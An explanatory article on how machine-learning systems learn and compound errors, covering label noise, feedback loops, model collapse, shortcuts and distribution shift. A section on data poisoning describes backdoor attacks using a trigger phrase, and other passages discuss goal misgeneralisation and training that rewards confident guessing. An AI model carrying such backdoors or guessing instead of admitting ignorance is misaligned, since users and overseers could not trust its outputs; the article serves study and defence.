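# How learning systems come to learn wrong things, and how errors in training data and reward compound

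## How a learner changes, and when an error grows

In machine learning, engineers adjust a program until it fits a set of examples or earns high scores, instead of writing its rules by hand. Most of what people now call AI is built this way, including the large language models behind chatbots. Such a program can make mistakes that nobody wrote into it. Some fade with more training, some persist, and some make further mistakes more likely. Which of these happens depends largely on how the program changes as it learns and whether its own output is fed back into its training.

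### One small update

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Large language models have hundreds of billions. For any question, the parameters fix how much probability the model gives to each possible answer. Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer in the training data. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, writes the standard procedure, gradient descent, as:

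θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L

Here θ is the parameters, t counts the steps, ∇L is the slope of the loss L with respect to each parameter, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. At each step, the learner computes which direction to move each parameter so that the loss falls, moves it slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next example.

Consider a toy model whose only parameters are one score per answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, it gives Sydney 70%, Canberra 20% and Melbourne 10%. The answer in the training data is Canberra. With this loss, the step raises Canberra's score by η(1 − p), where p is Canberra's probability, and lowers every other score by η times that answer's probability. At η = 0.1, Canberra's score rises by 0.08, Sydney's falls by 0.07 and Melbourne's falls by 0.01, which raises Canberra's probability to about 22.4%. After a few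 hundred such steps, the model answers Canberra nearly every time.

Now suppose the answer in the data is Sydney. The same formula raises Sydney's probability from 70% to 71% and lowers Canberra's to 19.3%. The calculation does not depend on which city is actually the capital of Australia.

Real models use the same parameters for every question, so an update on one example also changes the answers to others. Ren shows this with handwritten digits. One update on an image of a "4" makes the model more confident that the image is a "4", but it also makes the model more likely to answer "4" for an image of a "9", because it represents the two images similarly. Its answer for an image of a "0" barely changes. Training on a wrong label likewise affects the model's answers for similar examples.

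All of this is supervised learning, in which the training data supply the answer. Reinforcement learning supplies a reward instead, a number that scores whatever the model did. The model's rule for choosing its next action or output is its policy, and training tries to shift the policy towards higher reward. For language models Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the many published methods down to one recipe: pick a question, have the model write several answers, have some outside judge mark them, and update the model with

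θ ← θ + η·(1/M)·Σ Zᵢ·∇log π(yᵢ|x)

where π(yᵢ|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer yᵢ on question x, M is the number of answers, and Zᵢ is a weight that depends on the marks. This is the supervised step with a weight in front. The catch, as Davis and Recht note, is that the model itself produced the answers it now trains on. An answer it never produces can never earn a reward. An answer it does produce, and that the judge marks as good, becomes more likely whether or not the judge was right.

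### The signal and the truth

Training fits a model to the signal it gets. People sometimes assume, with some justification, that a large enough model will sort true from false on its own, because truths are consistent with each other and errors aren't. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

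When the errors were random, the correct solution scored 59% in the largest of the main models (86 million parameters), while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model of any size preferred the truth. The correct solution scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the length of the texts. With a different false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each problem, the correct solution scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and he has no explanation for this. So a model can still prefer the truth to a consistent false rule. But any advantage the truth had in these experiments came from patterns in the text, which a false rule can also supply.

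Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model can learn to produce falsehoods even from text that contains none. In their example, no pattern lets the model work out a stranger's birthday, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can then reinforce guessing, even when every answer is graded accurately. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero.

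### What a learner can get wrong

The smallest error a system can learn is a single wrong answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 artificial documents written as if cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). The model then used the false figure even when nobody had asked about it, such as when writing code for a smart oven.

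A wrong rule does more damage because it produces wrong answers in every case it covers, including cases that were never in the training data. Krestnikov's consistent errors were of this kind.

A system can also learn the wrong goal while every answer and action in training is right. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to carry parcels to a loading bay that always has a red lamp above it. "Go to the bay" and "go to the red lamp" produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. If someone moves the lamp, a robot with the second goal will steer skilfully to the wrong place. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the condition behind it, which is that two goals can be impossible to tell apart by behaviour in training and still lead to different behaviour outside it.

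In what follows, a model "believes" something, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, if it has a stable tendency to answer or act as if that were true. Philosophers call this a dispositional account of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The definition used here leaves open whether a model has any inner experience.

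*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers evidence on whether the word "belief" fits language models. The researchers gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, one of which was screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then inferred a single hidden number for each case from a model's replies to some prompts, and used it to predict that model's replies to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the replies correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The method worked much less well for weaker models.

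Stability is a matter of degree, though. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Slocum and colleagues saw this in a model they had trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

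### Where loops come from

A fixed dataset can teach a model many wrong things, but the model's errors don't feed back into the data. If one label in twenty is wrong on the first pass, one in twenty is still wrong on the hundredth, though later passes may fit the bad labels more closely. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) contrast this with self-training, where the model from one round helps make the data for the next.

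A feedback loop requires that a learner's outputs affect its later inputs, targets or rewards. A robot that takes a wrong turn sees a corridor it would otherwise not have seen. A model's guess can go into the training set as if it were a correct label. In reinforcement learning, the model's current behaviour determines which outputs get a reward at all. Some loops are unintentional. *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) analyses the case where websites record a model's outputs and developers later scrape them as training data, so that a bias in the model becomes a bias in the dataset.

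Errors can compound through such loops in three ways, which differ in what carries the error forward.

**Along a sequence of actions**, a learner's errors can carry forward through the situation they create, even if its parameters don't change. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes this in language models on long tasks. A model's earlier mistakes remain in its context (the text it is working from) and make further mistakes more likely. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context let the models keep going for longer, on a task that didn't need the older turns.

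**Across training updates**, an error persists in the model's parameters. Rewarding a bad output makes the model produce it more often, so it receives more reward at the next update. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as an answer key, determines the reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the effect for RLVR, showing that each update changes an output's probability in proportion to its current probability. Any mistakes in the answer key enter the same feedback loop.

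**Across generations of models**, errors pass through the data that one model produces and the next trains on. *Break Step* (2026) summarizes the theory that these errors build up gradually over generations, but stay within bounds if the real data remain in the training set. Without the real data, the eventual result can be model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

Ng and Dodgson's experiment isolates this last route and shows that a training loop can fail even when a filter lets through only correct work. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to delete junk files without harming protected ones. In each round they trained a fresh add-on to the same original model, using 500 fixed examples and recent attempts that had passed an automatic check, so only data carried over between rounds. Every run with ordinary supervised training stopped between rounds 6 and 8, because the model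 no longer succeeded often enough to fill the next dataset. With a modified loss, which gave less weight to words to which the model assigned low probability and kept the model close to the original, all three runs completed ten rounds, with an average success rate of 92.3% at the end.

### The error recursion

One line of algebra is enough to compare these loops. Let e(k) be the size of the error after k rounds, where a round may be an action, an update or a whole generation. Then

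e(k+1) = a·e(k) + b

The fresh error that each round adds is b. The amplification factor, a, is the number by which a round multiplies the error already there. Starting from zero, the error after three rounds is b + ab + a²b, and after k rounds it is b(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a), or simply kb if a is exactly 1. With b = 1:

| Rounds | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
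| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 9.95 | 50 | 1,164 |

When a is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a). With b = 1, that is 2 when a is 0.5, 10 when a is 0.9, and 100 when a is 0.99. When a is exactly 1, old error doesn't fade and each round adds one more unit. When a is above 1, the error grows by more each round. The columns for 0.9 and 1.1 look much alike for the first few rounds, so a short trial may not reveal whether a is above or below 1.

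Published analyses of particular loops often take nearly this form. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, study image generators that learn in each generation from a mixture of real data and their predecessor's output. If α is the share of real data, their version of a is at most √(1 − α). With 10% real data, this bound is 0.95, which makes b/(1 − a) about 19 times the fresh error. With half real data, the bound is 0.71 and the multiple is 3.4. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds that real data shrink the old error while each new round of training adds to it.

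Filtering a model's output before training on it mainly affects b. In *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had product recommenders generate plausible customer histories and train on those that passed a consistency check. Their bound on the next round's error is a fraction of the previous error plus a penalty for bad histories that pass the check. As the model improves, the first term shrinks but the penalty remains. They use this to explain why gains level off or slightly reverse in late rounds.

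This literature also has thresholds like a = 1. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they next learn from, and proves that repeated retraining converges if the data react weakly enough. If any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped, retraining can diverge.

A learner that converges can still be wrong. The image generators in Khelifa and colleagues' analysis, for example, reliably converge to a blurred version of the real data.

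The recursion is useful for comparing one loop with another, but it is too simple to forecast any of them. Real values of a and b shift as training goes on. The recursion also treats error as a single number, which leaves out its direction. If a = 1 and each round's error is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical total after 50 rounds is about 7, not 50, because most of the errors cancel. Systematic errors don't cancel this way. The choice of measure matters too. In Ng and Dodgson's experiment, runs that switched to the modified loss at round 3 had almost the same average success rate at round 9 as runs that used it throughout (85.5% against 85.8%), yet in all three matched pairs the datasets behind the runs had drifted further apart. The 1,164 in the table can't be a percentage of wrong answers. Growth of that sort stops when the model is already wrong every time or, as in the file-cleanup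 runs, when the loop runs out of usable data, and the formula includes neither limit.

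## Wrong labels in a fixed set of training data

Large datasets nearly always contain some wrong labels. People who label photographs get tired or confuse similar animals, and programs that take labels from the text around an image often pick the wrong word. The pattern of these errors, known as label noise, often matters more than their number. The noise is random if the errors can fall anywhere, and systematic if they follow a pattern, as when annotators keep labelling wolves as huskies.

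### What a network learns first

A large neural network can fit almost any labels, including meaningless ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a class drawn at random. An image network trained on the original labels scored about 86% on new photographs. When trained on the random labels, it fitted them perfectly but scored only 9.8% on new photographs, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. No rule connected the images with these labels, so the networks must have memorised them. Such networks can still learn real patterns, but the results mean that a network's design alone cannot account for its success on new data, as *From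 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

When only some labels are wrong, networks usually learn the common pattern first and memorise the exceptions later. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-back images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of CIFAR-10 labels at random. Their network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but by the end of training it predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

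*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports when a simpler kind of network memorises wrong labels. With 40% of the labels corrupted, the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the corrupted examples after five passes through the data. Its accuracy on new examples peaked between the third and sixth passes. It began memorising the wrong labels around the tenth to twelfth pass, and had memorised at least 96% of them after 200 passes.

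The factor 1 − p in the update rule explains this order. The more probability p the model already gives to an example's label, the weaker the push from that example. With ten classes, p starts at about 0.1 for each, so all examples push about equally hard and the correct labels have more effect because they are the majority. Later, a correctly labelled wolf image with p = 0.95 pushes with a strength of only 0.05. If the network gives p = 0.02 to the label "husky" on a mislabelled wolf image, that image pushes with a strength of 0.98, as hard as about 20 correct examples. A network with enough parameters can eventually fit the wrong label by using details unique to that image. Liu and colleagues prove that the same two stages occur even in a simple linear model.

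A model can memorise wrong answers and still learn the general rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums that included errors such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models became nearly perfect both at repeating the wrong answers and at solving new sums.

Networks usually learn the pattern behind the right labels before they fit the wrong ones, but this order can reverse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fitted the wrong labels first, on arithmetic and on MNIST, when every update used the entire dataset. Most training uses small batches, so this may be rare in practice.

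### Why random errors cancel

Suppose there are K classes, and a share α of the labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. For images of wolves, the label "wolf" then has a share of 1 − α, and each wrong label has α/(K − 1). "Wolf" is still the most common label as long as

1 − α > α/(K − 1), which is the same as α < (K − 1)/K

With ten classes and errors spread evenly across the other nine, the true label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the errors go to one other class, the true label stops being the most common at 50%.

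| Labels that are wrong | True label's share | Each wrong label, errors spread over nine classes | Wrong label, all errors in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 6.7% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below the (K − 1)/K threshold, a learner can do as well with the noisy labels as with the true ones. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates of the label frequencies become exact as the data grow.

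Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) came close to that threshold in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. For every correctly labelled MNIST digit, they added 100 copies with random labels. Since a random label is right one time in ten, the true digit received about 11 labels out of 101 and each wrong digit about 10. Their best network still scored 91% on clean test images. Most of the random labels' effects on the network cancelled out, leaving a small but consistent push towards the correct answer.

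That cancellation takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. Rolnick and colleagues also kept all their clean examples and only added noise. More often, wrong labels replace right ones, and accuracy then falls much sooner. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gave 87.0% accuracy with 20% random noise and 53.8% with 80%, even though 80% noise is still below the theoretical limit.

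### When the errors follow a pattern

If annotators label 40% of wolves as huskies, a learner that picks the most common label will still label a clear picture of a wolf correctly. If they mislabel 60%, it will call every wolf a husky. Priebe and colleagues tested this kind of noise by changing a share of each class's labels to the next class, and their networks stayed accurate until the share approached half. Rolnick and colleagues likewise found that accuracy stayed high until the most common false label was almost as frequent as the true one.

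If annotators mislabel one class more often than another, a learner can pick the less likely answer even when both error rates are below one half, because many examples are ambiguous. Suppose a certain kind of blurry photograph shows a wolf 60% of the time and a husky 40% of the time. If annotators label 40% of the wolves as huskies and 10% of the huskies as wolves, the label "wolf" appears on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of these photographs. The learner will answer "husky", even though a wolf is more likely.

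Real errors mostly follow patterns. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines ten popular test sets, the held-back examples researchers use to score finished models. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers judged each flagged example, or each of a sample in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure was 0.15% for MNIST, 5.8% for ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

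On mislabelled test images, larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often, presumably because the training images were mislabelled in the same ways. A standard test would therefore score some of a large network's mistakes as correct. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the networks. But Northcutt and colleagues calculate that on ImageNet, a small network would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

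Tests for language models contain similar errors. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, are flawed. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 125 of 612 medical questions, most of which the researchers had picked because leading models disagreed on them or all models failed them. Without the 125, every model scored two to three points higher and the ranking barely changed. But *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that when the leaders are within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels can decide which comes first.

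Errors in benchmarks can also end up in training data. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traces wrong labels that developers copied from older benchmarks into newer ones and into training data for reward models.

### False statements in training text

A language model's training text has no separate labels, but each next word serves as one, so a repeated false statement works much like a repeated wrong label. Krestnikov's gap between random and systematic errors also appears in the answers his models wrote. The largest of his main models solved 52.8% of test problems if the errors in its training data had been random, but only 35.5% if they had followed one false rule. Models preferred the false rule to the truth in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. The result was similar when Krestnikov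 mixed real Wikipedia paragraphs with altered ones in which, for example, "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models showed no preference for the real versions.

Those models started with no knowledge. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested models that already had some. They continued training language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on many rewordings of 52 facts, replacing a share of the answers with plausible false ones (the fastest animal became the tiger). With 10% false statements, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. With 50% it was 27 to 33%, and with 90% or more it was over 55%. The share of unclear answers barely changed, so the models mostly switched from right answers to wrong ones. The switch tended to come suddenly, after long stretches in which a model's preference hardly shifted. The extra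 training covered only these 52 facts, however, and a normal update with varied text would probably have a weaker effect.

A model may learn false facts from a text even if it can identify the text as artificial. Slocum and colleagues had an unmodified Llama model rate documents they had invented to teach false facts. For many subjects, the model rated the documents as very likely machine-written, but it still adopted the false facts when they trained it on them.

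### Data poisoning

Anyone can put text on the web, so an attacker can plant documents there, hoping developers will train on them. Researchers had usually assumed that such an attack needs a certain percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor, so that a model would produce gibberish only after a particular trigger phrase.

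The attack worked with 250 planted documents on models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

This is probably consistent with the majority argument, although it looks like a contradiction. The effect of an error depends on how common it is among similar examples. Correct labels on other wolves can outweigh a wrong label on one wolf, but ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so it does little to counteract the planted documents. Close to 100% of the texts with the trigger contained the gibberish.

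General damage to a model does depend on the percentage of training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly C·εᵃ, where C and a are constants fitted to the results. In a simple theory where the model's parameters shift smoothly with ε, a is 2, so doubling the corrupted share quadruples the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training time.

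Anthropic, which ran the backdoor study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. It is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a related test, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

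### Remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or ending training after the network has learned the pattern but before it memorises the noise. Developers need some trustworthy labels to tell when to stop. Stopping early also keeps the network from learning some unusual but correct examples, which networks tend to learn late as well. Developers can also slow memorisation, and Arpit and colleagues got the best results from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites evidence that methods which train only a small set of parameters usually tolerate wrong labels better than full retraining does.

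Robust losses instead change the penalty to reduce the influence of the labels that fit the pattern worst. Those labels have the most influence under the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label, because the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a robust loss called generalised cross-entropy raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1% when 40% of the labels were randomly wrong. When the errors followed a pattern from class to class, at the same 40% setting, it lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.7%. Liu and colleagues' own method, which pulls the network towards its earlier predictions, reached about 90% in both cases. Its gain was smaller on a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, where an estimated 38.5% of the labels were wrong. There it raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.9%.

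If the error rates are known, arithmetic can correct for them. Of the blurry photographs, 40% carried the label "wolf". Solving 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4 gives p = 0.6, the true share of wolves. In practice someone has to estimate the error rates, and with 100 classes there are 10,000 of them. In the same comparison, a correction of this type cut accuracy on a 100-class dataset from 48.2% to 31.1% at 40% random noise.

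Developers can also look for wrong labels and fix or remove them. Detection has improved but is far from complete. Only 51% of the labels that Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm flagged were wrong, so deleting them all would have removed nearly as many good labels as bad. In Land's audit, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 16 invalid questions that an earlier clean-up of the same tests had missed.

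Detectors that compare each label with a model's prediction also fail when most examples of a class share the same wrong label. If more than half the wolves in a dataset are labeled "husky", the model learns that wolves are huskies, and the detector flags the correct labels. Fixing this takes knowledge from outside the dataset. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, models picked out the doubtful word-sense labels, but independent experts decided what each label should be.

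## Distribution shift: rules and goals that fit the training data but fail elsewhere

A model can learn a wrong rule from data that contain no errors. Suppose that in a set of correctly labelled photographs, every wolf stands on snow and every husky stands on grass. A rule that identifies the animals by their background then gives the same answer for every training image as a rule that identifies them by their appearance. Both rules have the same training loss, so training can produce either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a similar experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, whose classifier learned to call any animal on snow a wolf and any other animal a husky.

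Snow is a *shortcut* because it predicts the right answer in training but doesn't make it right. The mistake stays hidden until the model has to classify a husky in snow. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use.

When several rules fit the data, the learner's inductive biases (its built-in preferences) largely determine which one it learns. These biases come from the design of the network and the training procedure. Chance also matters because training starts from random parameter values. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect learners to favour rules that use simple features and, in reinforcement learning, goals that yield reward more often than the intended one.

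### A shortcut that is right 95% of the time

Real shortcuts usually have exceptions. Take 1,000 training photographs, half of wolves and half of huskies, with 95% of the wolves on snow and 95% of the huskies on grass. The rule "snow means wolf" is right for 475 wolves and 475 huskies, or 95% of the time. Where the pattern is reversed, with 95% of the wolves on grass and 95% of the huskies on snow, the same rule is right 5% of the time. Compare it with a rule that uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time everywhere, because some photographs are blurry:

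| Animals on their usual background | Background rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% (reversed) | 5% | 90% |

The background rule makes fewer mistakes on the training data, so a learner that could use only one of the two features would do better there with the wrong feature. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

A large network can use both features, but learning the background first weakens the pressure to learn the animal. Suppose all the photographs are clear. Under the update rule described earlier, each example pushes with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At the start p is about 0.5, so the 1,000 examples push towards recognising the animal with a combined strength of 500. Once the network relies on the background with 95% confidence, the 950 typical examples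 push with a strength of 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions with 0.95 each. The total is then 95, about four-fifths less than at the start. Researchers call this loss of pressure gradient starvation. The network can then remove most of the remaining pressure by memorising details of each of the 50 exceptions, as it would to fit wrong labels.

### A bound on error under distribution shift

Most theory in machine learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, drop this assumption and prove a limit on a classifier's error in new conditions. For a choice between two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that the learner could choose satisfies

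ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d + 4·√[(2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m] + λ

- ε_T(h) is the rule's error rate in the new conditions (T stands for target), and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the training conditions (S stands for source).
- d measures how much the two sets of conditions differ in ways that matter to this learner. Take any two rules it could choose, and compare how often they disagree in training with how often they disagree in the new conditions. d is twice the largest gap for any such pair, measured on m unlabelled examples from each side.
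- The square-root term allows for chance in those samples. It shrinks as m grows, and it increases with v, a measure of how flexible the learner's set of rules is (its VC dimension).
- λ is the error of the best single rule for both conditions, added up over the two. If λ is large, no rule works well in both.

The proof compares h with that best single rule, h*. In the new conditions, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½·d higher than in training, apart from sampling error. In training, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

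Suppose a learner can choose only between the background rule and an animal rule that is always right. The two rules disagree on 5% of the training photographs and 95% of the reversed ones, so ½·d is 0.9. Because the animal rule is always right, λ is zero. If there is enough data to ignore the square-root term, the bound for the background rule is 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, which is exactly its error rate in the reversed conditions. The bound for the animal rule is 0.9, even though that rule makes no mistakes. The bound therefore limits the error rate in the reversed conditions, but it can't be used to tell whether the learner chose a rule that will fail there.

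The bound is also hard to use with large networks. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the square-root term is below 1. If v is one million, that takes roughly 700 million unlabelled examples from each side. λ can't be estimated from unlabelled examples, because it depends on the correct answers in the new conditions.

### Shortcuts in X-rays and photographs

A network can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut, much like the snow. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays and tested across three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a group of Indiana hospitals. The researchers scored each network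 by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. The network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of its apparent skill probably came from telling the two hospitals apart.

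Another network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital. Some images contained a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

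Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by building training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Score on new X-rays from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

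As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better on familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise (the last could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73), but the gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance.

A large difference between hospitals doesn't guarantee failure. The network trained to identify hospitals also recognised about 96% of the Indiana images, so Indiana was very different from both training hospitals by Ben-David and colleagues' measure. Yet networks trained at only one hospital, where the hospital could not serve as a clue, showed no statistically significant drop in performance on the Indiana images.

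In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately built a shortcut into a dataset called Waterbirds. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network fitted every training image and had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new ones, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average stayed high because the difficult combinations were rare.

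Early stopping, which helps against random label noise, made this much worse, and the network's accuracy on the worst combination fell to 6.7%. This happened because stopping early also keeps a network from learning unusual but correct examples, such as waterbirds on land, which here could correct the shortcut.

To remedy this, Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss on whichever combination currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. This method was unreliable on its own. In a test on hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst combination stayed at 41.1%, because the network already fitted every combination in training. Combined with early stopping, the method raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination from 6.7% to 86.0%, and with a strong penalty on large parameters, from 21.3% to 84.6%.

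This method requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and record the background of every training image. It also protects only against changes in how common each combination of bird and background is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rarest Waterbirds combination, and most existing methods lost considerable accuracy on the combination they handled worst. One of the best methods lost about 34.7%.

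### Shortcuts in language models

Large language models learn shortcuts too, and ordinary accuracy scores don't always reveal them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested a method called COCONUT, in which a language model reasons through internal numbers instead of written words. The researchers fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions arranged so that option C was correct 75% of the time. Its accuracy on other questions fell only slightly, but the share of its wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%.

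In agents, a shortcut can change the steps a model takes to reach a correct answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which don't. They put a meaningless tag resembling a web-index reference in front of every factual question. They then gave the trained model new mathematics problems with and without the tag.

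The tag raised the share of school-level problems on which the model searched the web from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), because the model could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. The reward in training had depended only on the final answer, so needless searches usually didn't lower it.

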